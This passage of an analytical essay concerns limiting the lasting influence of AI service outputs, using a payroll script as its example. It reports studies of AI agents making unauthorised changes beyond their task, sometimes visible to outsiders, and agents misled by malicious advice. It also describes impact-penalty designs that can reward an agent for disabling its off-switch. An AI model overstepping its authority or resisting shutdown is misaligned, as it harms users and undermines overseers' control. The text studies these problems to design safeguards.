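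Rounding overtime also fits neither of Drexler's categories. It isn't urgent enough to need a machine's speed or important enough to reach a senior manager. Much of what services leave behind will be small choices like this, so senior people could keep all their authority and almost never use it on these choices.

Ngo doubts that people will keep making even the strategic decisions. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, he argues that once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's implementation of it, the company no longer has a reason to employ a human in that role. Separate services might then merge into one system with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

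The example isn't conclusive, since someone who can't improve a plan can still decide what the company should try to achieve. But Drexler's prediction depends on people lacking confidence in AI decisions, and confidence tends to grow when nothing seems to go wrong. Managers whose payroll had run for ten years without a complaint would be very confident in it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry to whole societies. It argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system seeks power. Companies that insist on strict human oversight would probably lose to competitors that don't, and AI work may become too fast, large and complex to oversee closely. People would also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over. In payroll, that would leave fewer people able to judge whether a rounding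 rule is fair or lawful.

They also argue that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people, which gives institutions a reason to correct mistakes. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. A firm that underpays its staff has to worry that they will leave or strike. If AI did most of the work, flaws that hurt people would cost firms less. Voters might also have trouble forcing a correction, because companies could use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

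Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of human influence could become "effectively irreversible". If that happened, people might still have permission to edit every file but lack the money, skill or leverage to get a change adopted.

This is a conceptual argument, and several of its steps could fail. The claim about competition assumes that oversight is expensive compared with what it saves, which wasn't true for Bun. Gergely compares the $165,000 bill to a year's base salary for an engineer at a mid-tier company, and at that rate 11 days of supervision would cost about $5,000. A rival without the supervising engineer would have saved around 3% and might have ended up with a program full of empty functions. Supervision would cost relatively more on projects with weaker tests, because people would have to check more of the work themselves.

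*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalled, human work would keep more of its value, and people would keep more of the influence that comes with it. But the hope that AI will make old artifacts easy to revise relies on the same assumption. If AI stopped improving after the third year in the table, the format would keep gaining 36 dependents a year, and the effort needed to change it would start to rise again.

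## What could limit the influence of outputs as well as services?

An output becomes harder to change as other things come to depend on it, so limiting its influence early should be easier than repairing damage later. Drexler lists six external constraints that developers can apply without understanding how an AI system works inside. All six act on the service, so the last column of the table goes beyond his list with suggestions for extending each one to outputs.

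| Drexler's constraint | What it limits in the service | Possible extension to outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge metering | The range of information it receives | Control which stored outputs it may read |
| Model distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) | The amount of information it holds | Cap the amount it may leave behind |
| Checkpoint and restart | What it retains from earlier work | Restore the shared store as well |
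| Focused curricula | What it learns in training | Keep unreviewed outputs out of the training data |
| Composition of specialists | How much of a complex task it handles | Control which outputs pass from one specialist to the next |
| Optimisation as a constraint | The effort it spends outside its task | Charge it for side effects |

Checkpoint and restart is the clearest example of a measure that limits a service but not its outputs. A firm could return its coding service to the same saved state every morning, so that the service retained nothing from the day before. But the repository would still contain the previous day's code, and the service would read it as soon as it started work. Drexler points out that digital systems have distinct physical memory, which lets developers cleanly separate performing a task from learning over time, but a shared store like the repository partly undoes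 that separation.

Developers could instead limit the outputs themselves by restricting where an episode may write and which earlier outputs it may rely on, capping how long an output stays in use, and requiring a person's approval before an output can start further services.

### Where an episode may write

A limit on writing lists what each episode may change. The firm might let the payroll service change the script and its tests, but not the tax tables or the wiki.

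*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines this kind of limit. An agent exceeds its authority if it makes any change during a task that the user hasn't authorised, apart from some routine bookkeeping. The study tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task contained a trap that could lead the agent to make an unauthorised change. In one, a user asks for a reply to a customer about an outage, and the agent might also comment on a linked internal ticket.

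Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, which the agent should have asked about before changing anything. On the clear tasks, 4.1% of the runs that achieved the user's goal still included an unauthorised change, and a test that checked only the goal would have passed them. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls a related problem "harmful success" and warns that users may miss the damage because the finished task reassures them.

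These rates are probably too high for ordinary office work, which has fewer traps. The differences between tasks are more informative. Agents overreached in about 22% of runs when the target belonged to a series or thread and in 21% when related records were in another tool, but in only 9% when the target stood largely alone. The study reports this only as a correlation, but linked records plausibly offer more opportunities to overreach. A large stock of outputs that build on one another would contain many such links.

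The study measured unauthorised changes without blocking them. A firm could block them with file and database permissions, which work whether or not the model follows its instructions. Somebody would have to list the permitted changes for each kind of task, and too short a list would stop useful work. But staying within the list need not make a model much less successful. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 achieved the user's goal about equally often, in 88.1% and 87.6% of runs, although GPT-5.4 overreached in 7.5% and DeepSeek in 23.9%.

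Permissions can't stop a service from making a bad change where it is authorised to write. The payroll script was the one file the service was supposed to write, so limiting which files it could write would not have stopped the rounding.

### What an episode may rely on

A firm could let its services build only on code that a person has reviewed, or let them use a wiki page as information but not as instructions. Chen and colleagues mention Progent, a control that addresses whether stored content may fill in the details of a command, such as which account a payment goes to. They also argue that an output's success in one task is evidence that it is useful, but does not give permission to reuse it everywhere. A note that helped with last month's payroll would therefore need separate approval before it could guide other services.

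Models may be too easily swayed to set these limits for themselves. *Under the Influence* (2026) gave agents advice from an outside source while they worked on tasks in three settings. Malicious advice cut Claude Opus 4.8's performance by 75% in web navigation but by 10% in merging code. A model's performance without advice did not reliably predict its performance with malicious advice. Most old code is not malicious, and honest mistakes may reduce performance by a different amount. Still, it seems safer for software outside the model to enforce a reading limit.

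A strict limit would also block useful material, such as the stored records that helped agents in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. In *Under the Influence*, good advice raised Qwen3.8-27B's performance by 28.3% on average but Claude Opus 4.8's by only 3.3%, so such a limit would hurt some models much more than others.

Reading limits work only as well as the reviews they depend on. If a reviewer missed the rounding and approved the script, other services would have more reason to rely on it than they had before the review.

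### Expiry dates

A lifetime limit makes an output stop working on a set date unless someone renews it. Websites already prove their identity with certificates of this kind, and browsers warn visitors once a certificate has expired. With a one-year limit and no renewal, the payroll script would issue 4,800 payslips instead of 48,000.

Renewal gives someone a reason to open a file that seems to be working, and the payroll manager never had one. If each yearly check had an independent 30% chance of catching the rounding, the chance of it surviving all nine checks in ten years would be 0.7⁹, or about 4%.

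These checks take time, and the amount depends on how many outputs people let expire. Suppose services add 100 outputs a year, each output comes up for renewal every year, and people renew 80% of them. The stock levels off at 500 outputs, which requires 500 renewal decisions a year. If people renew everything, both numbers grow without limit.

Expiry can also cause failures. If the full payroll system's 600 features had one-year limits spread evenly over the year, one would expire about every 15 hours, and a missed renewal could leave people unpaid. Firms would be tempted to renew automatically, as many websites do with their certificates. A program can confirm that someone still controls a website, but automatically renewing a script would skip the check that the expiry date was meant to prompt.

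An expiry date doesn't follow copied content either. If a service copies the rounding into the holiday-pay calculator the day before the script expires, the copy gets a new one-year limit. Developers could make each output inherit the earliest expiry date among its sources, but they would need good records of those sources, and the expiry of one old component could disable a large program.

### Approval before an output spreads

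An output can multiply its effects by starting other services, like the trigger that orders a patch whenever the payroll totals don't match. A firm could require a person to approve any output that starts a service, schedules itself or sends something outside the firm. This would tend to lower *R* in the branching model, because each automatic step would have to wait for a person's decision.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* describes a type of trap in which an agent asked to move a meeting also sends unrequested notices to outside partners. Across all the tasks, about half of the runs with unauthorised changes included one that people outside the workspace could see. Requiring approval for everything sent outside would have brought that half to someone's attention, but it would also have interrupted many agents that were doing as they should.

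Approvals take human attention. If services propose 200 triggers a day and each takes a person three minutes to judge, reviewing them all takes ten hours. People with that workload tend to rush approvals or find a way around the rule, much as the software company that He and colleagues studied routed work around human review. The firm could instead approve a whole class of triggers once, but that approval would be a lasting output with no end date.

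Requiring approval also does nothing about imitation. A clerk at another firm can copy the payroll script without setting off any trigger.

### Putting a price on side effects

Permissions, dates and approvals don't measure how much an output changes the world. Some AI safety researchers have tried to measure that change and subtract it from the system's score. This would be a way to carry out Drexler's suggestion that developers penalize AI systems for unintended effects.

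Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, penalise an action by how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most the agent could achieve on goal *i* if it took action *a* in situation *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

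*P*(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

and the agent's score is

*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λP*(*s*, *a*) / Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

Here *R*(*s*, *a*) is the task reward, and *λ* sets how heavily side effects count. Dividing by the total makes the units used to score the goals roughly irrelevant.

The other goals don't have to matter to anybody. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to make an agent cautious, presumably because breaking things gets in the way of many goals at once. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later reported that an agent avoided many side effects in much larger worlds using a single random goal, with "modest overhead".

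The formula concerns the agent's own abilities, and a stopped service has none. For the payroll service, *Q*ᵢ could instead stand for what the firm's later services could achieve. Suppose there are two other goals, paying people for exact minutes and reporting hours to the pension provider in quarter-hours. Script A overwrites the time-clock records with rounded figures, while Script B rounds only on the payslip and keeps the records. The values are invented, and *λ* is 0.67, the default in the grid worlds.

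| | Task reward | *Q* for exact minutes | *Q* for quarter-hours | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Script A | 1.0 | 4 | 13 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 1.0 − 0.67 × 9/20 = 0.70 |
| Script B | 0.9 | 9 | 11 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.9 − 0.67 × 2/20 = 0.83 |

Script A does slightly better at the task itself, but script B ranks higher overall whenever *λ* is above about 0.29. The penalty favours the script that lets the firm correct its mistake, although neither script pays people properly.

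Three of script A's nine penalty points are for making quarter-hours easier to supply. Turner and colleagues deliberately penalize improvements as well as losses. An agent that is about to be switched off could achieve more by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. This choice is awkward for lasting outputs, because people write software libraries to make many later goals easier, and the formula would count a good library's help as a large side effect.

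*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) uses a chemical plant to illustrate the underlying problem. If the plant's AI controller is penalized for the total mass of waste, it may choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. Designers can weight effects by how good or bad they are, but then they have to specify much of what the penalty was meant to let them leave out.

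### Effects that come later

An artifact has most of its effects after delivery, when a penalty is most likely to miss them. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that will shut down unless it disables a switch within two steps. Under its only other goal, the agent gets a point for each step it stays on, and each later point counts 0.996 times as much as the one before. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is the difference between these values, so it is 1 instead of 250. The simplest version of their agent failed a test of this kind.

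Much also depends on the baseline, the state of the world with which the penalty compares the agent's results. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, show that some natural choices lead to strange behaviour:

- With the starting state as the baseline, the agent has an incentive to prevent changes that it didn't cause. In one test, it takes sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry diner can eat it.
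- With a world in which the agent never acted as the baseline, it has an incentive to undo its own work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt puts the vase back afterwards, because the vase would otherwise have broken. A payroll service might similarly deliver its script, collect the reward and delete the file.
- With a world in which the agent skipped only its latest action as the baseline, it has no reason to undo its work, but delayed damage can escape the penalty. If it drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling at the next step, so doing nothing then also ends in a broken vase.

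One remedy for delayed damage is to simulate what would happen with and without the agent's latest action, and penalize the agent for the difference. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found that this can fail. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't remove the penalty, so the agent has no incentive to close it.

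They recommend comparing the world with one in which the agent did nothing from the start of the episode. They would also keep rewarding the agent while the task stays done, so that it doesn't undo its work. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off, and consider the problem unsolved.

Even that baseline can miss accumulated influence when many short episodes share a store, because each episode starts with everything earlier episodes wrote already in place. Suppose each episode may make the quarter-hour format at most 1% harder to replace. If all 600 episodes that build the payroll system reach that limit, the increases compound and the format becomes about 390 times harder to replace, although no episode has exceeded its limit. Preventing this would require a limit for the whole project and a running total kept across episodes.

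The effects of a script are also much harder to simulate than those of a vase. To estimate the script's effects in its seventh year of running payroll, developers would have to predict the tax rules, the firm's staff and whatever other services had built on the script by then.

### How much usefulness would the limits cost?

The weight *λ* is hard to set even for a simple agent. If it is too low, the penalty doesn't prevent harm, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing useful. In the grid worlds of Turner and colleagues, no agent with *λ* above 1 reached its goal. Reaching the goal ended the episode, and with it all the abilities that the penalty measured, so the score for success was 1 − *λ*. Designers often start with a high value and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the workable range can be very small, and a single reduction may then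 take the agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted this kind of penalty to language-model agents. In its tests, always taking the cautious option solved fewer than half as many coding tasks as working without restrictions.

Lasting outputs make the trade-off worse, because their benefits and harms both grow the longer they stay in use and the more things are built on them. Suppose 95 of a firm's 100 scripts each save ten hours of clerical work a month, and the other five each cost staff 47 hours of pay a month. The table compares three policies over ten years, assuming that each yearly check catches 30% of the remaining bad scripts and never rejects a good one.

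| Policy | Clerical hours saved | Hours of pay lost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every script | 114,000 | 28,200 |
| Delete every script after a year | 11,400 | 2,820 |
| Renew each script yearly after a check | 114,000 | about 9,100 |

Deleting everything cuts both the harm and the benefit by 90%. Renewal does far better in this example, but it requires about 870 checks and works only as well as those checks do. It also doesn't guarantee an end date, since people could keep renewing a bad script indefinitely. Of these policies, only deletion guarantees that a script stops, provided nobody has copied it.

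Deleting outputs could be less wasteful if AI services can replace them quickly. If a new script takes ten minutes to write, the firm could order a replacement every year and keep most of the savings. But a replacement from a similar model may well round overtime down too, and programs that relied on the old script's quirks may break.

A less burdensome approach is to limit what an output can do while it stays in use, as Borg does with Google's scheduling rule. For payroll, a separate program could compare the minutes people worked with the minutes the firm is about to pay for, and hold the payment if anyone is more than a minute short. This would have caught the rounding in the first month without limiting how long the firm could use the script. But someone would have had to decide in advance that people should be paid to the minute, and the firm would have to keep the checking program running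 for as long as it used the script.
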